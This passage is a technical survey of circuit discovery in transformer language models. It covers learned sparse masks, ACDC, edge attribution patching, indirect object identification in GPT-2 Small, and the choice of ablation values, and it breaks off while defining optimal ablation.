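# Finding small circuits in neural networks by training sparse masks with gradient descent

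## What a circuit is and how small ones were first searched for

A circuit is a small part of a trained neural network that is enough to produce one of the network's behaviours. Searching for circuits is part of mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to recover the algorithms inside a network from its components. Researchers found the early circuits in language models by hand. Automatic methods followed in 2023, and mask learning is one family of them. It gives every candidate part of the network a switch, then trains all the switches together by gradient descent to preserve the behaviour, with a penalty on the number left on. The network's weights stay frozen.

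### The example sentence

Much of this work tests GPT-2 Small, a language model with about 117 million parameters that OpenAI released in 2019, on one kind of unfinished sentence, such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the correct next word is "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) called this task indirect object identification (IOI) and chose it because a simple rule solves it: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains.

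A language model gives every word in its vocabulary a raw score, the logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. The usual measure of success on IOI is the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 Small has a mean logit difference of 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1 for the right name over the wrong one. The right name has the higher logit in 99.3% of the sentences.

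### The model as a graph

GPT-2 Small is a transformer. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers. Twelve layers then process these vectors. Each layer has twelve attention heads, which move information between token positions, and one MLP block, a small network that works on each position separately.

All these components communicate through a running sum, from which each takes its input and to which each adds its output. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this sum the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel, since it does no processing of its own. The paper also shows that the heads of one layer, which textbooks present as a single block, are mathematically equivalent to independent heads that each add their own output to the sum,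 so researchers can treat every head separately.

Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, write the input of each component out in full. If $y_0$ is the initial vector and $f_i$ is the function that component $i$ computes, then

$$y_i = f_i\Big(y_0 + \sum_{j \text{ upstream of } i} y_j\Big).$$

Each term in the bracket is a separate connection. A node is a part of the network that computes a value, such as a head or an MLP block. An edge is a connection through which one node receives another node's output. Because the sum includes the outputs of all earlier components, a head in the last layer has an edge from every node in the first layer.

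The researcher chooses what counts as a node. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) split each head's input into a query and a key, which determine where the head reads information from, and a value, which determines what information it moves. Divided this way, GPT-2 Small has 32,923 edges. Of these, 31,320 lead into the heads' inputs, 1,014 into the MLP blocks and 157 into the final output. The remaining 432 connect each query, key and value to its own head.

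A circuit is a subset of nodes, edges or weights proposed as enough for one behaviour. Wang and colleagues found a circuit for IOI that has 26 of the model's 144 heads. In the example sentence, "duplicate token" heads detect at the second "John" that the name has occurred before. "S-inhibition" heads carry that signal to the end of the sentence, where it makes "name mover" heads attend less to "John". The name movers then copy "Mary" to the output. One edge in this circuit is the link from an S-inhibition head in layer 8 to the query of a name mover in layer 9.

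### Taking parts out

Researchers test a proposed circuit by ablating parts of the model, which means replacing each part's value so that it no longer carries its normal information. The replacement may be zero, an average over many sentences, or the value from a different sentence, and the choice can change which circuit they find.

Activation patching, the variant that takes values from another run, needs three passes through the model. The experimenter first runs the clean sentence and records the output. The experimenter then runs a corrupted sentence, such as the same one with "Mary gave a drink to" at the end, so that the right answer becomes "John", and stores every internal value. In the last pass, the model processes the clean sentence again, but with one part's value replaced by the stored one. If the logit difference collapses, the part mattered. When the part is an edge, only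 the node at its receiving end gets the corrupted value, and all other nodes that use the same output still get the clean one.

Applying the same operation to everything outside a circuit isolates the circuit. Its output is then well defined, and one can compare it with the full model's.

### The problem, stated formally

Let $G$ be the set of all edges and $C$ the circuit. For a clean input $x$ and its corrupted partner $\tilde{x}$, the full model gives a probability distribution $p_G$ over next tokens and the circuit gives $p_C$. Bhaskar and colleagues put the task of circuit discovery as

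$$\min_{C \subseteq G}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,\tilde{x})}\Big[D\big(p_G(\cdot \mid x)\,\big\|\,p_C(\cdot \mid x,\tilde{x})\big)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad 1 - \frac{|C|}{|G|} \ge c.$$

The left side of the constraint is the sparsity, the share of edges removed. With $c = 0.99$ the circuit may keep at most 329 of GPT-2 Small's edges. $D$ measures how far apart the two distributions are, and the common choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

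$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_G \,\|\, p_C) = \sum_t p_G(t)\,\log\frac{p_G(t)}{p_C(t)},$$

where $t$ runs over the vocabulary. It is zero when the distributions agree and positive otherwise. For a sense of scale, suppose the full model were certain of "Mary" and the circuit split its probability evenly between "Mary" and "John". The divergence would be $\log 2$, or about 0.69.

Trying every subset of edges is infeasible. Each edge is either in the circuit or out of it, so GPT-2 Small's 32,923 edges give $2^{32{,}923}$ candidate circuits, a number with 9,911 digits. Fixing the size in advance hardly helps, since there are more than $10^{210}$ ways to choose just 68 edges. Every practical method is a shortcut, and none of those described below is guaranteed to find the best circuit.

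### What a good circuit should achieve

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria that most later work has kept in some form. $F(M)$ is the average logit difference of the full model, $F(C)$ is that of the circuit alone, and $A \setminus B$ is $A$ with the parts in $B$ ablated.

Faithfulness is how closely the circuit alone reproduces the full model's output. Wang and colleagues measured it as $|F(M) - F(C)|$, the difference in performance $F$ between the model $M$ and the circuit $C$. They got 0.46 for their circuit, which retains 87% of the model's performance.

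A circuit is complete if it contains everything the model uses for the task. A faithful circuit can still be incomplete. If a model computes the answer in two parallel sub-circuits and either one suffices, a circuit with just one of them is perfectly faithful but leaves out half of the mechanism. Formally, the gap $|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$ should be small for every subset $K$ of the circuit, meaning that the circuit and the model behave similarly when the same components are removed from both. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the name movers in GPT-2 Small at once, the logit difference fell by only 5% because "backup" heads compensated. Their 26-head circuit includes these backups, yet a targeted search still found subsets $K$ for which the gap reached 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. A smaller, naive circuit without the backup heads scored better on faithfulness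 (a gap of 0.1) but was much easier to prove incomplete.

Minimality says that the circuit should hold nothing superfluous. Wang and colleagues asked, for each node $v$, whether there is some set $K$ such that $|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$ is large. All their nodes passed, though some changed the logit difference by little more than 1% of the model's total. Passing this test does not make a circuit the smallest possible. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish four grades of minimality:

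- **Quasi-minimal:** the circuit has at least one part whose removal breaks faithfulness.
- **Locally minimal:** removing any single part breaks it.
- **Subset-minimal:** removing any group of parts breaks it.
- **Cardinally minimal:** no faithful circuit has fewer parts.

A paper that calls its circuit "minimal" may mean any of these.

Researchers also disagree about how to measure the other two criteria. Conmy and colleagues prefer KL divergence to logit difference because a search can find circuits whose logit difference exceeds the full model's. On IOI, they obtained circuits with logit differences above 15, when the full model's was about 4. In *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024) object to KL divergence over the whole vocabulary because it penalises a circuit for differences irrelevant to the task, so they measure task accuracy instead. Since nobody can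 check every subset $K$, they also replace Wang and colleagues' completeness criterion with a complement test. They ablate the circuit, keep the rest of the model, and check whether the behaviour disappears. This test takes far less computation and would detect the missing half in the parallel example.

### Greedy search: ACDC

Automatic Circuit Discovery (ACDC), the method of Conmy and colleagues, automates what researchers had been doing by hand. It goes as follows.

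1. Run the model on the corrupted sentences and store all internal values.
2. Start with the complete graph and order the nodes from the output back to the input.
3. At the current node, pick one incoming edge, substitute its corrupted value, and measure the KL divergence between the full model and what is left.
4. If the divergence has risen by less than a threshold $\tau$ since the previous step, drop the edge for good. Otherwise put it back.
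5. Continue until every incoming edge of every remaining node has had its test.

A larger $\tau$ gives a smaller circuit. Because $\tau$ limits the damage from each removal but not the total, the damage from thousands of removals that each seem harmless can still add up.

ACDC's results were good enough to establish the approach, with few false inclusions but many omissions. On the "greater-than" task, where the model must complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, ACDC kept 68 edges, all of them in the 262-edge circuit that Conmy and colleagues had reconstructed from earlier manual work. On IOI, one run returned nine heads, all among the 26 in Wang and colleagues' circuit.

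ACDC is slow because it needs one test per edge, and each test is a forward pass over the whole dataset. The number of passes is therefore linear in the number of edges, although Syed, Rager and Conmy, whose rival method is described below, call it exponential in the number of nodes. An IOI run with 50 sentences and undivided heads took 8 minutes on an A100 GPU, while runs that kept more than a tenth of the edges sometimes took several hours. CodeLlama-13B, a 13-billion-parameter model for programming, has 3.88 million edges, so it would need almost 120 times as many tests as the IOI run, each on a model about a hundred times larger.

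Hadad and colleagues analysed an idealised greedy search in which the circuit must stay within a fixed tolerance after each removal. A single pass guarantees only that the search reaches a quasi-minimal circuit at some point. Repeating the passes until no single part can be removed gives a locally minimal circuit. In the worst case, the number of tests this takes grows with the square of the number of parts, which is about a billion tests for GPT-2 Small. Even then the search can miss the smallest circuit, because it may be possible to remove two parts together when neither can be removed alone.

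Conmy and colleagues also reported other problems with ACDC. Its results depend on the threshold, the metric and, in one of their experiments, the order in which the algorithm visits the edges. ACDC also tends to miss heads that work against the right answer, which exist in the IOI circuit. It never found them when the objective was the logit difference. With KL divergence, it found them only at very low thresholds, in a circuit of 443 edges that also contained many heads absent from the manual account. ACDC also handles redundancy badly. If either of two inputs is enough to turn a component on, ACDC removes whichever it tests first, because the other still turns the component on, and then keeps the other, so the resulting circuit is faithful but incomplete.

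More recent evidence suggests that ACDC does not find a unique circuit. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) ran it repeatedly on a simple copying task in five Pythia models and extracted 75 circuits. Runs under the same conditions kept different edges, but the resulting circuits were functionally interchangeable on the task.

### Attribution: edge attribution patching

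The other early approach, attribution, scores the importance of every part of the network, usually from gradients, and keeps the parts with the highest scores. This avoids testing edges one at a time. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) applied attribution to edges in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* and called the method edge attribution patching (EAP).

Let $L$ be the metric, for example the logit difference, and let $e_{\text{clean}}$ and $e_{\text{corr}}$ be the values that an edge carries in the clean and corrupted runs. Activation patching would measure the change in $L$ directly. EAP estimates it by assuming that $L$ changes along a straight line:

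$$\Delta_e L = (e_{\text{corr}} - e_{\text{clean}})^{\top}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial e_{\text{clean}}}.$$

This is the amount the edge's value would change, multiplied by the slope of the metric at the starting point. The two forward passes give the values, and a single backward pass gives the slopes for all edges, so the number of passes doesn't depend on how many edges the model has. EAP averages the scores over many sentence pairs, ranks the edges by absolute score and keeps the top $k$.

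EAP is a crude estimate, but it worked surprisingly well. Syed and colleagues compared how well EAP and ACDC recovered three circuits that people had found by hand, and EAP did better on two. They acknowledge that this test is imperfect because the manual circuits contain errors.

EAP's estimates are poor. On a task of completing Python documentation, in a four-layer model small enough to patch every edge, Syed and colleagues found only a weak relation between EAP's scores and the true effects ($R^2 = 0.27$), and they judged that EAP overstated the effects about twofold. The errors arise because EAP uses the metric's slope at one end, but the metric often curves between the clean and corrupted values. EAP fails completely when the metric is KL divergence from the full model. This divergence is at its minimum, zero, when nothing has been ablated, so every slope there is zero and EAP gives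 no information. Its users must choose another metric, such as the logit difference.

EAP also fails on a redundant pair of inputs. When both inputs are on, a small change to either has no effect, so EAP can score both zero and drop them, whereas ACDC would keep one. More generally, EAP scores each edge with all the others intact, so, as Bhaskar and colleagues point out, it ignores how an edge's importance depends on which other edges are present. This is a serious omission when the circuit leaves out 99% of the edges.

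Later variants correct for the straight-line assumption. EAP-IG, by Hanna and colleagues, averages the slopes at several points between the two values. The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) says it is meant to make the circuits more faithful, and Bayat Makou and colleagues report that a version of EAP-IG has the best average score on MIB, a 2025 benchmark for such methods. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a second-order correction. Syed and colleagues made the simpler suggestion of using EAP to discard most edges quickly and then running ACDC on the rest.

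### History: from network pruning to mask learning

Mask learning is older than either competing method, but it began as a part of network pruning, which removes weights to make a network smaller or faster. Pruning goes back at least to work by LeCun, Denker and Solla in 1989. Hassibi and Stork hoped in 1992 that pruned networks would also be easier to interpret, but according to Conmy and colleagues, little came of that for a long time.

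Two developments brought pruning closer to circuits. The first was a way to train on-off switches by gradient descent with an L0 penalty, which is proportional to the number of parts kept. Louizos, Welling and Kingma published it in 2018. The second was the pruning of whole components. Michel, Levy and Neubig ranked attention heads by importance in 2019, and Wang, Wohlwend and Lei applied learned masks to groups of weights in language models in 2020. Cao, Sanh and Rush then used trained masks to interpret models in 2021. Their method, subnetwork probing, froze the model's weights and trained a mask over them to test whether a small subnetwork already held a given kind of linguistic information.

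In 2023, Conmy and colleagues adapted subnetwork probing to compare it with ACDC. They removed the classifier that Cao and colleagues had trained on top of the network and changed the objective to KL divergence. The original method scaled weights towards zero, but in the adapted version each mask value interpolated between a node's clean and corrupted values. The masks applied to whole nodes, so every node that was kept also kept all its connections to the other remaining nodes. In 2024, Bhaskar and colleagues masked edges instead, and Yu and colleagues trained masks on edges and individual weights together.

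## Defining the behaviour and choosing which parts to mask

The prompts used to train a mask define the behaviour the circuit must preserve. The researcher also chooses which parts of the model the mask can switch off. These two choices determine much of what researchers can learn from the circuit.

### Prompts, partners and splits

A good prompt ends just before a token that is clearly right or wrong, so you can score it by comparing a few logits. IOI, greater-than and the gendered-pronoun task all have this form. In the gendered-pronoun task, the model should complete "So Evan is a really great friend, isn't" with "he". The model must also be able to do the task, or there is no behaviour to find. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (Elhelo, Globerson and Geva, 2026) trained masks to locate single facts, after discarding those that the model could not retrieve reliably in all the question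 formats tested. Its results therefore apply to well-known facts.

Each prompt needs a corrupted partner with a different correct answer and the same number of tokens, so that values from the two runs line up. Bhaskar and colleagues made partners by swapping the name or year in a template for one from another example. In interchange ablation, removed parts take their values from the partner, so the choice of partner limits which parts can enter the circuit. A part that takes the same value in both runs can be removed without changing the output. If the partner of the Mary and John sentence keeps both names and changes only who gives the drink, a head that only detects which names occur will seem useless. The same head may enter the circuit if the partner is about David and Bob.

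The score also needs to be chosen carefully. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*, scored the greater-than task by the probability of years more than ten above the starting year, minus that of years more than ten below it. They meant the ten-year margin to stop a circuit from succeeding by always answering 99, but 99 still counts as right for every starting year up to 88. The other part of their training loss guards against such a circuit by comparing the circuit's whole output distribution with the model's.

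Earlier studies usually evaluated a circuit on the same examples they had used to find it. Bhaskar and colleagues split the data to avoid rewarding overfitting. For IOI, they used 200 examples for training, 200 for validation and 36,084 for testing. With such a split, researchers fit the mask on the training set, choose settings such as the sparsity on the validation set, and use the test set only at the end. If the split is random, the test covers new names in familiar sentences. Testing new wording as well requires holding out whole templates. Elhelo and colleagues did this by training on five phrasings of each question and evaluating on two others.

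### What a single template hides

Conmy and colleagues ran IOI with one sentence template, whereas Bhaskar and colleagues also used a version with 30. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, show that a prompt's wording can affect its circuit. They traced a separate circuit for each prompt, without training masks, by following the signals that determine where attention heads attend. Their prompts used 15 wordings and both orders of the names. In GPT-2 Small, the circuits fell into two groups according to the order of the names, and wording made no clear difference. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, the circuits grouped mainly by wording.

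In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", the correct name, "Kelly", comes second. Four attention heads mark "Kelly" with a signal that a language model labelled "second item in a parallel pair", and a name mover head in layer 9 uses this signal to find the name. When the correct name comes first, this signal doesn't help, and the same name mover relies on more general cues about repetition and sentence structure. The model's labels are only suggestive, but the difference in the signals doesn't depend on them.

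A researcher who trains on one order of names may therefore mistake half of the mechanism for the whole. Mixing the orders avoids this but can hide how the mechanism differs between them, because a mask over heads keeps the name mover either way. It is worth comparing a mask trained on all the templates with masks trained on each one separately.

### The right answer or the model's answer

A mask can be trained to produce the correct answer or to reproduce the model's own output, including its mistakes and uncertainty. The two targets give different circuits even on IOI. As with ACDC, a search that rewards only the correct answer tends to drop the heads that make that answer less likely, so the circuit scores higher than the model it is meant to describe.

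Bhaskar and colleagues used the KL divergence from the full model as their target. Haider and colleagues added a second term that pushes the right answer's logit above the wrong one's by a set margin. In their comparison on IOI, their circuit had a logit difference of 5.01, against 3.62 for a circuit from Bhaskar and colleagues' method, but its KL divergence from the full model was also higher, at 0.466 against 0.169. One would expect this pattern from the extra term, but the two methods also mask different units, which may contribute to the difference.

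The model's own output is a better target than the true answer for studying how the model computes its answer. The true answer suits tests of whether the network contains the information at all.

### The candidate units

The table compares the units that researchers have masked, with counts for GPT-2 Small. It groups neurons with channels, which are the individual coordinates of the vectors that a component reads or writes.

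| Unit | Switches | What a reader learns | What it cannot separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single weights | up to 124.5 million | which parameters are enough for the task | an existing mechanism from one that the mask assembles |
| Neurons and channels | 55,296 | which coordinates inside a block matter | several features carried by one neuron |
| Heads and MLP blocks | 156 | which components take part | different functions within one component |
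| Edges between components | 32,923 | which component reads from which | different signals sent along one edge |
| Autoencoder latents | one per latent | which concepts the model represents | the components that compute them |

### Weights: Subnetwork Probing

Subnetwork probing, which the history above mentioned briefly, began as an answer to a problem with probes. To find out whether a language model represents, say, parts of speech, researchers used to train a small classifier on its internal vectors. If the classifier did well, nobody could be sure whether the model held the information or the classifier had learned the task. Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021), in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, proposed removing weights from the model instead of adding a classifier with a hidden layer. They froze the weights $\phi$ of BERT, an early language model, and minimised

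$$\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\mathbb{E}\big[L(f(x;\phi * Z),\,y)\big]+\lambda R(\theta).$$

Here $Z$ holds the mask values, which lie between 0 and 1 and multiply the weights, and $\theta$ holds the trainable parameters that control them. $L$ is the error against the true label $y$, and $R$ is the expected share of mask values that are not zero. A simple output layer, trained along with the mask, turned BERT's vectors into labels. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) reuses this method, with a threshold that sets every mask value to 0 or 1 after training.

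One switch can control a single weight, all of a neuron's weights or an entire matrix. For BERT's matrices, Cao and colleagues count about 42.5 million switches at one per weight, 55,296 at one per neuron and 72 at one per matrix. They used one switch per neuron in most experiments.

The masked BERT scored higher than a classifier with one hidden layer on part-of-speech tagging (93.4% against 90.3%), parsing (86.9% against 76.7%) and recognising names (87.9% against 84.8%). On tagging and parsing it did well even with 72 switches, not counting the output layer. The surviving weights for tagging were in lower layers than those for parsing, and those for names were higher still, in line with earlier findings.

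Cao and colleagues also ran both probes on BERT with randomised weights, where a good probe should fail. They concluded that masks were less able than the classifier to learn a task on their own, but the evidence is mixed. When they randomised everything, the mask scored 31% on names and the classifier 53%. When they kept the original word vectors and randomised the rest, the two were nearly level on parsing, at about 54%, and the mask reached 87.5% on tagging. The word vectors explain much of that tagging score, because many words have one usual part of speech. Still, a reader who saw only the 93.4% would overestimate how much of it came from BERT's training.

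Fine-grained masks can have millions of entries, and training that many can create an ability that the model did not use. Cao and colleagues cite work from 2018 in which Mallya, Davis and Lazebnik taught an image classifier new tasks only by choosing which of its weights to remove. Repeating the run on a randomised model is a way to check for this problem with little compute.

Weight masks are also hard to interpret, because a neuron stays active until every weight leading into it is removed. When Haider and colleagues tested Yu and colleagues' joint weight and edge masks on the IOI task, almost every MLP neuron remained active.

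### Components and neurons

A mask over attention heads and MLP blocks has few entries, and a reader can inspect each component that remains. It is less clear whether these components reveal anything specific to a task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compared such components with MLP neurons on six tasks in five models of two to four billion parameters. They used attribution rather than masks, keeping the 10% of nodes with the highest scores for each prompt, and defined a task's circuit as the nodes kept for at least half of its prompts.

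When circuits were made of components, the task's circuit covered a median of 88.6% of each prompt's own circuit, but ablating it lowered accuracy on its own task by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating other tasks' circuits did. With neurons, the task's circuit covered just 3.9% of a typical prompt's circuit, yet ablating it lowered accuracy on its own task by 29.4 points more than ablating other tasks' circuits did. MLP blocks account for much of the overlap between tasks. In one Llama model, they made up 14 of the 17 components that all six circuits shared.

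A second attribution method showed the same contrast, but the two methods' component circuits for the same task had an overlap (shared nodes divided by all nodes in either circuit) of only 0.23. The contrast is therefore more trustworthy than any list of the nodes in a circuit. It also suggests a problem for neuron masks, because a single mask is used for every prompt. If the model uses different neurons for different prompts, the mask must keep a great many neurons or lose accuracy.

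Haider and colleagues' multi-granular node pruning trains switches for attention blocks, MLP blocks, heads and neurons in one run, so there is no need to choose a single level. If a block's switch ends up off, everything inside it is removed too. GPT-2 Small needs 55,465 switches, nearly all of them for neurons and channels. A run took about six minutes and 6.3 GB of memory, compared with 46 minutes and 33 GB for edge masks. The method also handled the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on a single 40 GB graphics card.

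On IOI, the circuit kept 34 of the 144 heads and half of the MLP blocks, and it predicted the right name 95.8% of the time. It also kept 9,735 of the 36,864 hidden neurons in the MLP blocks, which is far too many to inspect by hand. Haider and colleagues report gains over other methods of at least 33.34% in MLP blocks removed and 59.8% in neurons removed, but these are differences in percentage points. The second figure also overstates the method's advantage, because none of the other methods masks neurons. On all three tasks, the method's circuits had a higher KL divergence from the model than circuits found with edge masks, though only slightly on greater-than.

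The IOI circuit also lacks every attention head in layer 8, where Wang and colleagues had found S-inhibition heads. A circuit can therefore score well without parts that careful manual work identified as important. The optimiser may have removed the whole layer because a single switch controls all twelve heads.

### Edges

A node mask doesn't show which of the selected nodes exchange information, a limitation that Haider and colleagues acknowledge. Edge masks do show this, but the number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of nodes. Even GPT-2 Small would have more than 600 million edges between MLP neurons in different layers, so edge masks have been limited to heads and whole blocks. An edge can also carry different signals on different prompts, as Franco and colleagues found for the inputs to a single name mover head.

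Node and edge masks can work in sequence. Haider and colleagues first pruned nodes, then trained edge masks on the remainder. On IOI, this raised the share of removed edges from 93.4% to 97.1% and needed 1.3 GB of extra memory, much less than masking the edges of the full model.

### Autoencoder latents

A neuron or head often serves several unrelated purposes. A sparse autoencoder is an additional network meant to separate them. It converts a vector from inside the model into a longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero for any given input, and then reconstructs the vector from the list. Each entry in the list is called a latent and ideally stands for one concept that a person can name.

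Marks and colleagues' earlier latent circuits needed three autoencoders in every layer. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B*, an interim report from the MATS research training programme, uses only four for a nine-billion-parameter model, all on the residual stream and about ten layers apart. Since later layers take all their input from that stream, each autoencoder captures everything they could use. The researchers then trained a mask over the latents so that the circuit's logit difference matched the model's.

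They also left out error nodes, which in the earlier work carried whatever an autoencoder failed to reconstruct. Error nodes distort any comparison of circuit sizes. A worse autoencoder lets more information bypass its latents, so the circuit seems to need fewer of them.

One circuit recovered 95% of the model's performance with fewer than 20 latents. The masks outperformed an attribution method on every task at the same number of latents, though the gap was small for subject–verb agreement. Ablating the 55-latent circuit for that task reduced the full model's performance to chance, so the model depends on those latents.

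In the most persuasive result, Gemma is given a Python dictionary of names and ages, followed by a lookup of one name. If the name is missing, the correct continuation is the start of an error message. The circuit relied on latents that detect repeated tokens, which suggested that Gemma was checking whether the name had appeared before rather than whether it was a key. The researchers then swapped the names and ages, so that "Ethan" was a value instead of a key. Looking up "Ethan" should now produce an error, but Gemma gave the digit "1" a probability of 66% and the error message 8%. The original prompts could not have revealed this mistake, because every repeated name in them was a valid key.

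Latent circuits of this kind show what information the model needs at four depths, but not which heads or MLP blocks produce it. They also suit some tasks poorly, such as IOI, where the circuits grew large because every name has to pass through all four autoencoders and needs a latent in each. Latents do not clearly avoid the trade-off that Li and Subramani described, either. In a preliminary test on a smaller Gemma model, latent circuits were about as specific to their tasks as neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent across prompts.

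### Masks for single facts

Elhelo and colleagues used masks over heads and MLP neurons to ask whether a model stores a fact once or separately for each way of asking about it. Their masks mark the parts to remove. For one fact in one question format, such as the capital of France as an open question, the loss combines four demands:

- Removing the selected parts should push the answer to chance level.
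- Inserting their normal values into a prompt with the subject blanked out should restore the answer.
- Neither intervention should affect other facts in the same format, or the same fact in other formats.
- The selection should be small.

For countries' official languages in OLMo-2-7B, removing the selected parts cut accuracy on the target by 29% to 89%, depending on the format. Accuracy on other facts and formats changed by at most 8%. Inserting the parts' values into the blanked prompt restored 69% to 102% of the lost accuracy. The main experiments forced the masks for different formats not to overlap. Even without that rule, the average overlap between their neurons was only 0.05, compared with 0.004 for random selections from the same layers.

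The loss explicitly rewards parts that are specific to one format, so the search was bound to favour them. The parts it found also worked on unseen phrasings, which is good evidence that such parts exist. This doesn't show that they are the only parts that encode the fact, and Elhelo and colleagues leave open how many other sets do. Finding masks this precise took a lot of compute, about 2,200 GPU-hours for 437 facts in three models.

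### One mask or one per position

Most of these methods use the same mask value at every token position, so a head that is kept is kept for the whole sentence, even if it matters at only one word. In IOI, the duplicate token heads act at the second "John", which a shared mask cannot show.

The Gemma 9B researchers trained a separate mask for each position, which was possible because their prompts followed fixed templates. This let them distinguish latents that matter at the looked-up name from latents that matter earlier in the dictionary. However, separate masks multiply the number of switches by the prompt length. With prompts of 64 tokens, the scheme of Haider and colleagues would need about 3.5 million switches instead of 55,465. Each position must also play the same role in every prompt. If the order of the names varies, the second word of an IOI sentence is sometimes the right answer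 and sometimes the wrong one, so the prompts need to be sorted by name order first. For free text, a mask shared across positions is the practical choice.

### Matching the unit to the question

Masking attention heads and MLP blocks is a sensible way to start finding which components take part in a behaviour, provided that the researcher also ablates the circuit on an unrelated task to see which components are not specific to that behaviour. Tracing how information moves between components requires masking edges, and pruning nodes first saves memory. Masking neurons suits attempts to remove one behaviour and preserve others, but the loss should then include the behaviours to be preserved.

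Latents are the best choice for finding out what the model represents, if good autoencoders exist for it. Weight masks suit the narrower question of whether a network contains some information at all, and the randomised control is most important for them. If two kinds of unit would both work, the one with fewer mask entries is safer, because training the mask is then less likely to create a solution that the network didn't already contain.

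## Choosing what replaces a removed part

The value that replaces a removed part affects how many parts the trained mask keeps and what researchers can conclude from the circuit.

### Five replacements

Let $A(x)$ be the value of a part on prompt $x$, and let $D$ be the distribution of task prompts. The table shows the five main replacements for one part, a name mover head at the last token of the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The head's normal output raises the logit of "Mary".

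| Ablation | Replacement for $A(x)$ | What the head adds in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | $0$ | nothing |
| Mean | $\mathbb{E}_{X' \sim D}[A(X')]$ | its average output over many IOI sentences, which favours no particular name |
| Resample | $A(X')$, with $X'$ drawn at random from $D$ | its output on an unrelated sentence about Alice and Bob, which raises "Bob" |
| Interchange | $A(\tilde{x})$, with $\tilde{x}$ the partner of $x$ | its output when the sentence ends "Mary gave a drink to", which raises "John" |
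| Optimal | $a^*$, a fitted constant | a fixed vector that disturbs the model's answers on IOI as little as possible |

These names are not standard. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) uses "resample ablation" for interchange ablation as well as for resample ablation. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) calls interchange ablation "counterfactual". Its partner prompts for IOI are the same sentences with random new names.

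Mean ablation also requires a choice of prompts to average over. Wang and colleagues average over IOI-like sentences with three unrelated names, separately at each token position. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) averages over all of the model's pretraining data. Averaging by position can leak information if the prompts differ in length, because only the longest prompt reaches the last position, so the average there is that prompt's own value. Li and Janson pool the late positions to prevent this.

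*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, splits a head's output into a mean $\mu$ and a deviation $\delta(x)$ that depends on the prompt. Mean ablation removes only $\delta(x)$, while zero ablation removes both. In IOI, $\mu$ could include the information that the next word should be a name.

### Blending the two values

Gradient descent needs switches that can be partly on. A switch $z$ between 0 and 1 therefore blends the part's normal value with its replacement $a$:

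$$v = z\,A(x) + (1 - z)\,a.$$

At $z = 1$ the part is intact, and at $z = 0$ it is fully ablated. With zero ablation, the formula reduces to multiplying the part by $z$. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) calls its version for interchange ablation a soft interchange intervention. In this version, the model recomputes the part's normal value from the inputs the part now receives, some of which other switches have altered. The replacement value comes from an undisturbed run on the partner prompt.

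Suppose the name mover head adds 2 to the logit difference between "Mary" and "John", and adds −2 on the partner prompt. Under zero ablation, a half-open switch leaves a contribution of 1 and a closed one leaves 0. Under interchange ablation, a half-open switch leaves 0 and a closed one leaves −2. Closing the switch therefore lowers the logit difference by 2 under zero ablation and by 4 under interchange ablation, so interchange ablation gives a stronger training signal to keep the head.

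The replacement also enters the gradient that trains the switch:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z} = \big(A(x) - a\big)^{\top}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial v}.$$

If $a$ equals $A(x)$ on every prompt, this slope is always zero, so only the sparsity penalty acts on the switch. Interchange ablation therefore drops parts from the circuit if they take the same value on both prompts.

### Deleted and misleading information

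Li and Janson distinguish two ways in which a replacement can damage the model's output. Deletion removes information about the prompt that later components would have used. Spoofing inserts misleading information. The inserted value may make the model treat the prompt as a different one, or it may conflict with information in the intact parts and push later components into states that never occurred in training.

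Their example is a classifier with two possible inputs and two labels, which relies on a single component to tell the inputs apart. If that component's information is missing, the best the model can do is give each label a probability of one half, and the KL divergence is $\log 2$. If the experimenter inserts the component's value from the other input, the model gives the wrong label a probability of one, and the divergence is infinite. The component carries the same information in both cases, so a measure of its importance should not depend on which replacement the experimenter chose.

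Resample and interchange ablation both risk inserting information that contradicts the rest of the input. In the indirect object identification (IOI) task, a name mover head whose output has been interchanged actively promotes "John". Interchange ablation limits the contradictions because the two prompts share most of their words. Resampling between sentences with different structures puts values computed for one word at the position of another.

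### The optimal constant

Li and Janson take the importance of a part to be the damage that remains under the best possible replacement, provided that the replacement contains no information about the prompt. Write $M(X)$ for the full model's output, $M_A(X, a)$ for its output with part $A$ set to $a$, and $L$ for the KL divergence between them. The optimal constant is

$$a^* = \arg\min_a\, g(a), \qquad g(a) = \mathbb{E}_{X \sim D}\big[L\big(M_A(X, a),\, M(X)\big)\big].$$

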